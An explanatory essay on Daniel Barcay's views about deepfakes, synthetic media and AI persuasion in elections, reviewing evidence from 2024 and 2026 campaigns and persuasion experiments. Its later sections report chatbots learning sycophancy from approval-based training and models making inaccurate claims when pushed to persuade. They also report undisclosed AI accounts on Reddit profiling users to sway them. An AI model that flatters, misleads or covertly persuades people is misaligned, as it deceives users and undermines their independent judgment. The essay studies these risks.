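# Daniel Barcay on AI deepfakes, synthetic media and election integrity

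## Who Daniel Barcay is and what he has said on the subject

Daniel Barcay is a technologist who led the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) from March 2024 to early 2026. CHT is a US non-profit that campaigns to change the incentives behind social media and AI. Barcay also co-hosted its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. In those years he mainly argued that AI companies are competing to know their users intimately, and that whoever controls a system with that knowledge can use it to change what people believe, buy and support.

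He held the post during the 2024 US presidential election, when many people feared that deepfakes (AI-made recordings of real people saying or doing things they never said or did) would mislead voters. Barcay said very little about elections. Most of what CHT said on the subject came from Tristan Harris, who founded the organisation with Aza Raskin, and from guests on the podcast. Readers have to infer Barcay's view of election integrity from his general comments on truth, persuasion and the design of technology.

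### From Google Earth to CHT

Barcay earned a degree in computer science from Pomona College in 2006, according to *Daniel Barcay*, his entry in The Org's online staff directory. He started as a software engineer at Google. There he worked on Google Earth, the location-sharing service Latitude and machine learning research, according to the Center for Humane Technology's staff biography, *Daniel Barcay*. He then became chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, Peter Thiel's hedge fund, where he built models to predict movements in global markets. As a vice president of product at Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph the Earth every day, he led the teams behind a platform for extracting usable information from the images. He was then a research fellow at Antikythera, a programme of the Berggruen Institute think tank that studies planetary-scale computing.

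None of these jobs, as CHT describes them, involved elections, content moderation or media forensics. Barcay brought CHT experience in building large data products, and he talks about AI as a product builder would, in terms of what a company rewards and what its designers then make.

Barcay became executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) in March 2024. By the middle of that year, the podcast listing for Harris and Raskin's *Your Undivided Attention* listed him as a third co-host. Julie Guirado has since succeeded him as executive director. A reposted announcement dates the handover to February 2026 and names Barcay a senior fellow. CHT's staff page *Julie Guirado* lists her as executive director, but Barcay's page still gives him the same title.

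### The attention economy, and what carries over to AI

CHT had a settled explanation of what went wrong with social media long before Barcay arrived. The Center for Humane Technology's *Explore every episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention* goes back to an April 2019 trailer, with the line that technology "has shredded our attention". Barcay (2025) gave his own version in *AI Is Capturing Interiority*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. He began with the rebuilding of the House of Commons after German bombs destroyed the chamber. In 1943 Winston Churchill resisted the architects who wanted a modern layout, because he thought the cramped facing benches had shaped the way the House did its business. Barcay drew the general lesson that a tool's design sets habits, and those habits decide much of what people do, rather than the tool simply serving purposes they already have.

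Social media is his main example. That May, he had explained the mechanism in *Echo Chambers of One*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast conversation with two MIT researchers. Platforms sell advertising, so they want people to keep looking at the screen. Their algorithms therefore push the most outrageous material they can find, and their designers remove stopping points, for instance with endless feeds. Rival companies compete on the same terms, in what Harris has called "a race to the bottom of the brainstem". The public ends up more polarized, more outraged and more dependent on the platforms. In the essay, Barcay went further, writing that these products "tribalized our discourse, eroded shared truth", made it harder for people to bridge their differences and eventually fractured whole polities.

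The early steps of this argument are easier to defend than the last one. Few people would deny that platforms paid by advertisers design for engagement. But Barcay also claims that this design broke up a common stock of facts, which is a large historical claim, and he cites no study for it in the essay. Partisan television and falling trust in institutions are obvious rival explanations, and he does not try to separate their effects from those of the feed. He treats the claim as settled and bases his reasoning about AI on it.

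Barcay thinks the incentive behind social media also drives AI. He told the MIT researchers that "the underlying incentive of user engagement is still there", but that companies now compete for affection and even intimacy rather than attention. He thinks the history of social media is relevant too, because people first dismissed warnings about it as alarmist and then dismissed the damage as inevitable. He wants a more honest debate about AI while its business models are not yet settled.

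However, people can see, quote and object to what others post in a feed, while a chatbot talks with one person at a time, responding to what that person has just revealed, and usually nobody else is watching. So if Barcay is right about the incentive, the damage to public life would be harder to see than it was with social media.

Two points in Barcay's essay bear on whether an AI company funded by subscriptions has less reason than one funded by advertising to keep people at the screen, though he did not address the question directly. He noted that Google, Perplexity and Microsoft were already racing to put advertising into their AI products. He also wrote that developers were increasingly using users' emotional reactions to train their models. The second point is stronger, because a model rewarded for pleasing people will learn to please them whether the company makes its money from subscriptions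 or advertising.

### Deepfakes, synthetic media and AI persuasion

People who argue publicly about AI and elections often conflate three issues, and Barcay has said much more about one of them than about the other two.

*Synthetic media* means images, audio, video or text made or altered with generative AI, whether or not the aim is to deceive. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A familiar kind is the face swap, which The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* defines as a video in which one person's identity replaces another's, "from eyebrows to chin and cheek to cheek". *AI persuasion* means changing a person's beliefs or choices through AI-generated messages or conversation.

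Before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, someone telephoned voters with a deepfake, a clone of President Biden's voice delivering a message he had never recorded. On *Democracy Decoded*, Campaign Legal Center's podcast on US elections, the lawyer Adav Noti pointed out that one person "with a budget of almost nothing" had reached thousands of primary voters. The presenter, Simone Leeper, said that the scheme had fizzled.

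Suppose the candidate's own campaign releases an advert with AI-generated scenes of the town as it might look after her first term, and labels them as AI-generated. The advert is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it doesn't show a real person doing something they didn't do. If the advert showed her opponent giving a speech he never gave, it would be a deepfake even with a label.

The last example is AI persuasion. A voter asks a chatbot about the election, and it spends ten minutes arguing for the candidate, using what he has told it about his rent. The replies are generated text, so strictly they are also synthetic media, but they need not contain anything forged. Every sentence could be true, and the voter could still change his mind for reasons he does not notice.

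A forensic tool can in principle expose the cloned voice, because the candidate either spoke those words or didn't. A label gives viewers the information they need about the advert. Neither helps much with the chatbot, which is the case that interests Barcay. People would want to know who instructed it, what it knows about the voter, and whether it would argue as well for someone else.

### The record by date and speaker

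CHT's most direct treatment of AI and voting came before Barcay started there in March 2024. In Harris and Raskin's December 2023 episode *How Will AI Affect the 2024 Elections?*, Harris interviewed Renée DiResta, who had led a team analysing Russian influence material for the US Congress, and Carl Miller, a British researcher of online politics. Two more episodes touched on deepfakes in February 2024, one on sexual images and one in which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, talked about preparing the public for fakes.

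The episode list for Harris and Raskin's *Your Undivided Attention* shows that in the summer of 2024 Barcay and Harris instead interviewed the biologist Kevin Esvelt about biological threats, and then the historian Margaret O'Mara and the journalist Brody Mullins about the technology industry's lobbying in Washington. The lobbying episode is the closest of these to democratic politics, though it concerns pressure on lawmakers, not voters. On 26 September, less than six weeks before the US election, Barcay spoke alone with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. The summary in Center for Humane Technology's *We Have to Get It Right* (2024) covers Marcus's doubts about generative AI and how society should manage its arrival. Two weeks later CHT did release an episode on telling real media from fake, but Harris hosted it, with Oren Etzioni of the detection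 project TrueMedia.org as his guest.

Barcay's own remarks on truth effectively begin with *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, a 2025 episode of Your Undivided Attention. He and Harris were introducing Naomi Oreskes, the historian who traced how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries manufactured doubt about science. Barcay said that when people are unsure what is true or whom to trust, "we struggle to make collective informed decisions". He was talking about how slowly societies respond to harmful industries, but the point also applies to elections, which are collective decisions. The published transcript has no speaker labels, so either host could have made the remarks that follow, about rich companies paying for campaigns to spread doubt, or the later objection that honest inquiry also requires people to live with uncertainty.

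In a conversation with the MIT researchers Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, which the Center for Humane Technology (2025) released on 15 May, Barcay granted that someone might deliberately use AI to split people apart, and called this "a real risk". He also worried that models learn to do this without anyone intending it, because they play whatever character the user seems to want. He feared they were "telling us what we want to hear way more than we think". Maes, not Barcay, then coined the phrase "bubbles of one" for people who share a worldview only with a flattering machine.

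Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which his team gave people the same chatbot but described it to them as a caring companion, a manipulator trying to sell a subscription, or just computer code. The description changed how people talked to the chatbot, which in turn changed its replies. Barcay compared this to a Rorschach test. He said a user who expects the absolute truth is likely to start a conversation that confirms that expectation. The experiment was not about politics, but his remark is one of his clearer ones on how a person might come to trust a machine too much.

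Barcay came nearest to electoral politics in the August 2025 essay. He wrote that a system with a full dossier on its user could turn that person's deepest longings toward buying a product or "joining a political movement". He also wrote that authoritarian governments could tune AI to rouse their supporters and pacify or confuse likely opponents. The essay does not mention elections, candidates or deepfakes. A 44-minute interview recorded in Turkey, *From Social Media to AI* (Claverie, 2025), followed a month later. Topics in its published chapter titles include polarization and intellectual humility, AI as a con man, and legal liability, but no title mentions elections or fakes.

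| Date | Podcast episode, essay or interview | Who spoke for CHT | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | Renée DiResta and Carl Miller | Harris | AI and the 2024 elections |
| 29 February 2024 | Audrey Tang | Not named in the listing | Democracy, deepfakes |
| 18 July 2024 | Kevin Esvelt | Harris, Barcay | AI and biological threats |
| 26 August 2024 | Margaret O'Mara and Brody Mullins | Harris, Barcay | Technology lobbying |
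| 26 September 2024 | Gary Marcus | Barcay | Doubts about generative AI |
| 10 October 2024 | Oren Etzioni | Harris | Detecting synthetic media |
| 21 November 2024 | Greg Epstein | Barcay, Raskin | Technology as religion |
| 20 March 2025 | Naomi Oreskes | Harris, Barcay | Manufactured doubt |
| 15 May 2025 | Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn | Barcay | Companion chatbots, flattery |
| 15 August 2025 | Essay in Persuasion | Barcay | Persuasion by AI |
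| 17 September 2025 | Harvest Series interview | Barcay | Social media's lessons for AI |
| Early 2026 | Recap of the Davos meeting | Harris, Barcay | The race to build AI |

Barcay has made no known statement about a particular election or political deepfake. He may have made a passing remark in the recordings of the 2024 episodes or the Harvest interview, but neither subject was important enough to appear in the published summaries. He has stated a position on persuasion and on the loss of common facts. Others can apply it to elections, but he has done little of that himself.

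CHT also addressed the subject under Barcay, in summaries that do not carry his name. In its summary of the Etzioni episode, CHT wrote that "Social media disinformation did enormous damage to our shared idea of reality", and that a flood of synthetic media now made the problem worse, with serious implications for democracy. This is the closest thing to an official CHT position on election-season fakes from his time as director. In 2025 CHT introduced an episode of *Your Undivided Attention* on AI and free speech by asking listeners to imagine a world whose most persuasive voices are not human. Barcay was responsible for this work as executive director, and it agrees with what he wrote in August 2025. Guests' views are even less attributable to him. In August 2024 CHT attached a notice to episodes saying that guests' views are their own, and that it supports and opposes no candidate or party.

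## Deepfakes and the loss of a shared reality

Warnings about deepfakes in elections usually conflate two claims. The first is that a single convincing fake, released at the right moment, could change who wins a close race. The second is that many fakes make people stop trusting evidence in general, including real recordings. Either could be true without the other. For example, trust might collapse in a country where no fake ever changed a vote.

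Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who then ran the detection project TrueMedia.org, told Harris in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology (2024) that he had become "obsessed" with what would happen if somebody released a single fake a day or two before the vote in a country as evenly divided as the United States. He traced the worry to a meeting with President Biden in July 2023, where Harris had given an economic example, a fake picture of the Pentagon being bombed and a sudden fall in the markets.

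In the interview, Harris said that people were already using deepfakes to influence elections. He also asked what it would take to treat the problem as the "Y2K for reality breaking down", a reference to the date bug that programmers around the world rushed to fix before 2000. This second remark is closer to the claim about trust, which CHT made directly in its written introduction to the episode.

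Barcay is not on record making either claim about deepfakes. His remarks on eroded truth and public uncertainty were about social media and industries that manufacture doubt. The claim about trust fits his reasoning better, because he writes about how a technology changes habits over years and rarely about single events. That is an inference, though, and the worry about a late fake is Etzioni's.

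### The late fake

A fake can decide an election only if it is convincing and comes out too late for the victim, reporters and officials to answer it before people vote. It must reach a lot of voters, and enough of them must be undecided, or so loosely attached to a candidate that they might stay at home. The race must also be close enough for those people to change the result.

Some invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose a candidate leads a state by 10,000 votes, and a fake about that candidate reaches a million voters. One in twenty, or 50,000, lean toward the leader but could still change their minds. Each one who switches to the opponent narrows the gap by two votes, so the fake has to switch just over 5,000 of them, about a tenth. If it only persuades them to stay at home, it has to persuade more than 10,000, or a fifth.

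*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the evidence on generative AI and elections, and cites an analysis by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The average effect on voters' choices was zero, as it was in nine new experiments. The comparison is imperfect because voters know an advert is an advert, whereas a fake recording is presented as evidence of something the candidate did. Still, anyone who expects one fake to switch a tenth of wavering voters overnight needs a reason to think it would work so much better than everything campaigns already pay for.

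Convincing deepfakes are no longer hard to make. TrueMedia.org built a quiz from political deepfakes posted on social media, and Etzioni reported that most people who took it could not tell what was fake. However, researchers found that political deepfake videos were no more deceptive than other kinds of fake news (Washington University in St. Louis news item, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). A Utah Valley University team found that deepfakes can sway opinion as effectively as real media (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). These results are compatible. A fake video seems to work about as well as a real one, and about as well as a lie told by older means. Deepfakes therefore give someone planning a late smear another tool, though not one that is obviously better than those already available.

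Etzioni gave two real examples, the New Hampshire robocall and a recording in Slovakia. The robocall used a clone of Biden's voice to encourage voters to skip the January 2024 primary. It went out two days before the vote and, according to WashU, reached 20,000 residents. There was still time to rebut it, and the state's attorney general denounced it the next day. Biden won easily on write-in votes, though his name wasn't on the ballot. The call may have kept some people at home, but nobody has shown that it did, and it could not have changed the winner.

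The Slovak case fits the scenario better. Two days before the September 2023 parliamentary election, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both denied the conversation had taken place. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points.

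The evidence doesn't support commentators' common claim that a deepfake decided the election. Smer had led many of the polls before the recording appeared, and five points is a large gap for one audio clip to open in two days. There is no reliable count of how many undecided voters heard the clip or how many changed their vote because of it.

In a smaller episode in Utah in 2025, someone posted an AI-generated image of false election results before the polls had closed, and Lieutenant Governor Deirdre Henderson shared a warning about it, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Although there was very little time to respond, an official with a wide audience still contradicted the fake.

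The late fake remains a coherent scenario, but no case has been confirmed. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the effect. If deepfakes could move five percent of an electorate, somebody would probably have noticed by now. But Etzioni was worried about nearly tied races, where a fake would have to move only a fraction of one percent to change the result, and no survey could distinguish a shift that small from noise.

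### Doubt about real evidence

Deepfakes may erode trust in real recordings even when they fool no one. People learn that convincing fakes exist and can't check every recording, so they begin to trust all of them a little less. A politician caught on tape can then call the tape a fake and expect some people to believe it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Vice President Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. The crowd was real, and many reporters had been there to film it.

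Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's Law AI Initiative, argued in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main harm from AI-made media "is not that people will be duped" but that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake. He added that people who consume a lot of artificial media may also come to care less about what is true. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that constant vigilance is tiring, so people start to assume that content is fake until somebody proves otherwise.

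To show that deepfakes are eroding a shared reality, researchers would need to find that people who have seen fakes rate authentic recordings as less credible, and still do so weeks later. A drop in Americans' trust in institutions would not be enough, because that trust was falling long before generative AI. To show the liar's dividend in particular, researchers would need to find that politicians who call a real recording fake keep more support than those who just deny the charge.

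A little evidence comes from a small German experiment described by Simon and Altay. Seeing a deepfake lowered the credibility people gave to every type of media, even after the researchers had told them it was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real from fake. However, each person saw only one short video under controlled conditions, and the researchers did not check whether the doubt lasted. On the liar's dividend, Simon and Altay call the risk real and cite limited evidence from Schiff and colleagues that the tactic can help politicians. They doubt that AI adds much to it, arguing that politicians have always had excuses available and that an excuse succeeds mainly because the audience already trusts the person making it.

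FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes another experiment, by the foundation of the AAPC, a trade body for American political consultants. Its researchers put AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos, and viewers became significantly more distrustful when they saw a disclaimer. Some of the videos were real, so the experiment comes close to testing what happens when a liar dismisses real footage as AI. A politician's denial probably has a weaker effect, though, because it doesn't look official like a printed disclaimer.

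If doubt spreads because people have heard that fakes are everywhere, then campaigners' warnings about fakes spread it too. Etzioni told CHT's listeners that everybody should be "appropriately skeptical", but it is difficult to judge how much skepticism is appropriate. A listener who learns only that they can't trust what they see has reason to doubt real recordings as well.

### The reviews of 2024

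Simon and Altay studied the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that the "tech-enabled Armageddon" forecasters had talked of hadn't happened, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered far more. PolitiFact similarly found that those who spread falsehoods during the 2024 US election still relied mostly on traditional techniques, such as staged or misrepresented images.

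The review's explanation is its more useful part, because it would apply to later elections too. Simon and Altay first consider the quantity of misinformation, and assume for the sake of argument that people will use AI only to produce more of it. Even so, somebody has to see it, and attention is scarce, especially during a campaign, when voters are already swamped with messages. Most people get their news from a few sources they know. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it, and they could already find as much as they wanted. More supply therefore changes little unless there was unmet demand.

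They concede that realism that is easy to produce helps liars more than newsrooms, since a newsroom has a reputation to lose. But they argue that liars seldom need realism. An old photograph with a new caption, or a video slowed down to make somebody look drunk, is good enough for an audience that likes the story. The source also matters more than the quality, so a shaky phone video that the BBC broadcasts will have more impact than a flawless one from an unknown account.

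They give much the same answer to what they call the "destabilization of reality". People judge a recording by who shows it to them, so doubt about unknown accounts need not spread to everything else. Societies coped with staged photographs and later Photoshop. Some people may even respond to seeing many fakes by relying more on the sources they already trust.

This is the weakest of their three answers, because it depends on those sources keeping both their standards and their audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. These were articles, not deepfakes, but real editors let them through. A broadcaster's reputation also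 doesn't help voters who trust no broadcaster, and Persily says Americans are losing faith in the institutions that used to tell them what was true.

Persily had made a different complaint during the 2024 campaign, in *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem* (2024). He acknowledged that thousands of deepfakes about the presidential election already existed, but argued that the panic over AI disinformation had proved "more of a democracy problem" than the images. Most Americans told pollsters they expected AI disinformation to decide the election, and a voter who believes this has a reason to reject the result. Simon and Altay also warn that alarmist talk could reduce people's trust in democracy and their satisfaction with it.

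Persily is probably right that the fakes of 2024 had little effect, but it is harder to show that the panic about them had more. People tell pollsters many gloomy things and then accept the election result anyway. Showing that the panic did harm would require evidence that people who expected AI to decide the election were less willing to accept the outcome because of that expectation.

CHT could fairly reply that its complaint was about damage to a shared idea of reality, which need not show up in vote totals. The same candidate might win by the same margin while the losers' supporters believe less and less of what they see. The failure of the 2024 predictions therefore counts heavily against the claim about single fakes and only lightly against the claim about trust. But this reply also rules out the easiest test, election results, so defenders of the claim about trust have to say what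 would count against it and then measure that. So far they can point to a brief effect in one small experiment and some limited findings on politicians' denials. That is enough evidence to take the claim seriously, but not to present the damage as an established fact, as CHT does.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were a harder test because campaigns used the technology much more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 33 adverts made or enhanced with AI in its first count in May. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports at least 164 by September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) gives the project's October estimate of spending as more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024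 elections. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, reports that $187 million total and says that groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the adverts.

These figures count any advert with visible AI imagery, including cartoons that nobody would mistake for film, so they don't measure deepfakes. The project also finds many of its cases through news reports and disclaimers, so it misses some, and it describes its total as an undercount. It could be missing many, since over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure in a report covered by *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

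The best-documented deepfakes of the campaign showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which he appears to stand before a Texas flag and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) explains that Talarico never filmed it. But according to PolitiFact, he had written the posts that the deepfake reads out. His opponent, Ken Paxton, later released a similar advert, which Axios reported went further by changing some of Talarico's wording and removing context from some of his remarks.

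Unlike the late fake, both adverts came from people who put their names to them, and they appeared weeks or months before the vote, which gave Talarico time to answer. He replied with an advert in which he walked through a warehouse of television sets playing the attacks on him. Another of his adverts carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". His campaign evidently thought, as Simon and Altay had suggested, that a glut of AI content might make authentic content more valuable.

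The adverts are more relevant to the claim about trust. A viewer of Paxton's advert sees real opinions, altered phrases and an invented performance, and cannot tell them apart without looking up the originals. Knowing that the video is synthetic may not help much. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that viewers might still feel worse about a politician after watching them do something bad.

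In a brief published in August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, examined whether voters could ask chatbots what was real. Its researchers tested six chatbots between February and August on election conspiracy theories, on spotting deepfakes and on requests for deceptive pictures, such as a dumpster full of ballots. The chatbots consistently pushed back against the conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves, wrote Ahmed, who worked on the study. The centre ran more tests in October and found that significant flaws remained.

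Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed one of the brief's authors and noted that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create election information. The study shows what the tools could do for a forger, but it can't show how many forgers used them or whether anyone believed the results. Chatbots had a limited audience as a check on fakes, since only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used one for information about the 2026 election.

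Early accounts published after the vote cover money, chatbots and officials' worries, but do not estimate how many votes were changed. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) summarised a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University days before polling. Survey data presented there showed that American election officials worried mainly about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and about whether it would undermine public trust in the process. These officials therefore share CHT's concern about trust, but repeated surveys of voters would be needed to find out whether Americans believe real footage less than they did in 2024.

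## Persuasion by AI systems that know their users

In his August 2025 essay, Barcay worries less about forged recordings than about ordinary conversations between a person and a chatbot. The essay covers commercial and political influence in general, not elections.

### The argument step by step

Barcay doesn't number his premises, but the essay contains five:

1. AI companies compete to capture their users' context, his word for a person's concerns, hopes, ambitions and relationships.
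2. A system with that context can read a user's moods and motives.
3. Advertisers and authoritarian governments have reasons to use such a system to steer people.
4. People will find this kind of influence hard to detect.
5. Training on users' approval teaches models to flatter and deceive, even where nobody intends it.

He supports the first premise with OpenAI's Memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on everything a user has ever typed into it. He objects that users get no meaningful choice over which personal details the system keeps, and says this limit is not technically necessary.

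Barcay claims that software can pick up a user's tone, infer their emotional state and spot friction with other people, so that "our social world is suddenly computable". An assistant that can do this can argue for a product, so it doesn't need to slip a link into its answer. He compares it to a con artist who wins somebody's confidence to exploit it.

The last premise doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Developers train models by rewarding some responses and penalising others, increasingly according to how users react. Barcay expects models trained this way to learn to flatter users, a tendency known as sycophancy. His example is a model OpenAI released in April 2025, which praised banal questions as deep and reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI called this an error and apologised, but Barcay thinks the training made such behaviour likely. He compares users to kings whose courtiers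 hide bad news because they could lose their positions for being honest. This leaves the king ignorant, which is a bigger problem than his vanity, and Barcay fears that billions of people will soon be in the same position.

AI companies almost certainly want personal data. It is less certain that knowing a person well makes it possible to change that person's mind. Researchers have tested this link, which Barcay treats as obvious.

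### Chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. They had told the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the person's views, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a summary of the team's paper in Nature.

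On a 100-point scale, likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her. Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points toward Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* gives the second shift as more than two points. The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the shifts averaged about ten points.

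A Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still votes for Trump, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides. Rand told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", though bigger than that of adverts. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about a candidate but seldom changed their vote. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

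The experiment supports Barcay in that a short conversation moved committed partisans in a bitter election. It gives less support to his explanation, because discussing policy with evidence worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities, and the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

### How much personal knowledge adds

A month before Barcay's essay appeared, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) released a much larger set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published that December. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

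They tried three ways of tailoring the argument to each participant. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models on that material plus nine other details, such as age, gender and party. Personal data added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect across the three methods, and no method added more than one point.

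Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to argue with facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Some of the more psychological approaches, including moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive it was.

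*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that quantity matters. The researchers had chatbots compete with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's minds on British policy. The chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. The chatbots' advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and held the chatbots to human length and speed.

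These results count against the idea that intimate knowledge of users is the main source of a chatbot's persuasive power. They don't settle the question, because an opinion score and nine details from a survey form are far less than the dossier Barcay describes. The models without personal data could also learn from what participants typed during the conversation, so the 0.43-point gain reflects only the added effect of supplying this limited data in advance.

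Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. Barcay could still be right about very rich personal data, but he would need evidence that it makes messages more persuasive, which thinner data mostly hasn't done.

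Barcay also warned that AI could steer people into joining a political movement, but most of these experiments measured opinions rather than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

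Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy built on concrete plans for acting reached 21.2, and a mixture of all the techniques reached 23.7. Psychological tactics therefore seem to matter more for action than for opinion, though the differences were modest and every strategy worked. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This fits Barcay's warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to rouse their own supporters, which may be easier than converting opponents.

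### Influence people do not notice

Chatbots persuaded people with factual claims, but many of those claims were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

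The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of accurate ones.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where zero means no relationship). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the system. They add that a company could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

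This supports Barcay's claim about detection, but for a different reason. He feared that users wouldn't notice a machine exploiting their private desires. In the experiments, participants missed false statements about public policy, which they could have looked up. A system could mislead voters this way without knowing anything about them.

AI systems may influence people without any intention to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade anyone. Readers have little reason to be on guard against persuasion in a historical summary.

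The clearest case of undisclosed AI persuasion outside a laboratory comes from Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people argue to test their opinions. The 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were AI, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the accounts' tactics. The system inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts and tailored its replies to them. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended.

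The Reddit accounts combined personal profiling and concealment, both of which Barcay warns about, using only public posts. The operation ran for four months on a forum full of people who enjoy finding fault with arguments, but this doesn't show that the profiling made the comments more convincing.

### Flattery and months of use

Barcay's claims about steering and sycophancy imply different political effects. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree with its user, which would harden the user's existing opinions rather than change them. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a 2026 paper on Brazilian politics, calls the result "personalized echo chambers". In the Nature experiment, people who talked with a chatbot on their own side became a little more committed, but their views shifted less than those of people who talked with one from the other side.

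There is better evidence that training can make a model less truthful without anyone asking for lies. In part of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. Among openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The fall was small, and the researchers were selecting for changed opinions rather than approval, but this is the mechanism Barcay describes.

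A harder problem is that Barcay is writing about relationships that last for years, while most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single encounter with a campaign's chatbot, but much less so about an assistant that someone consults every day, because each conversation could renew the effect of the last. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

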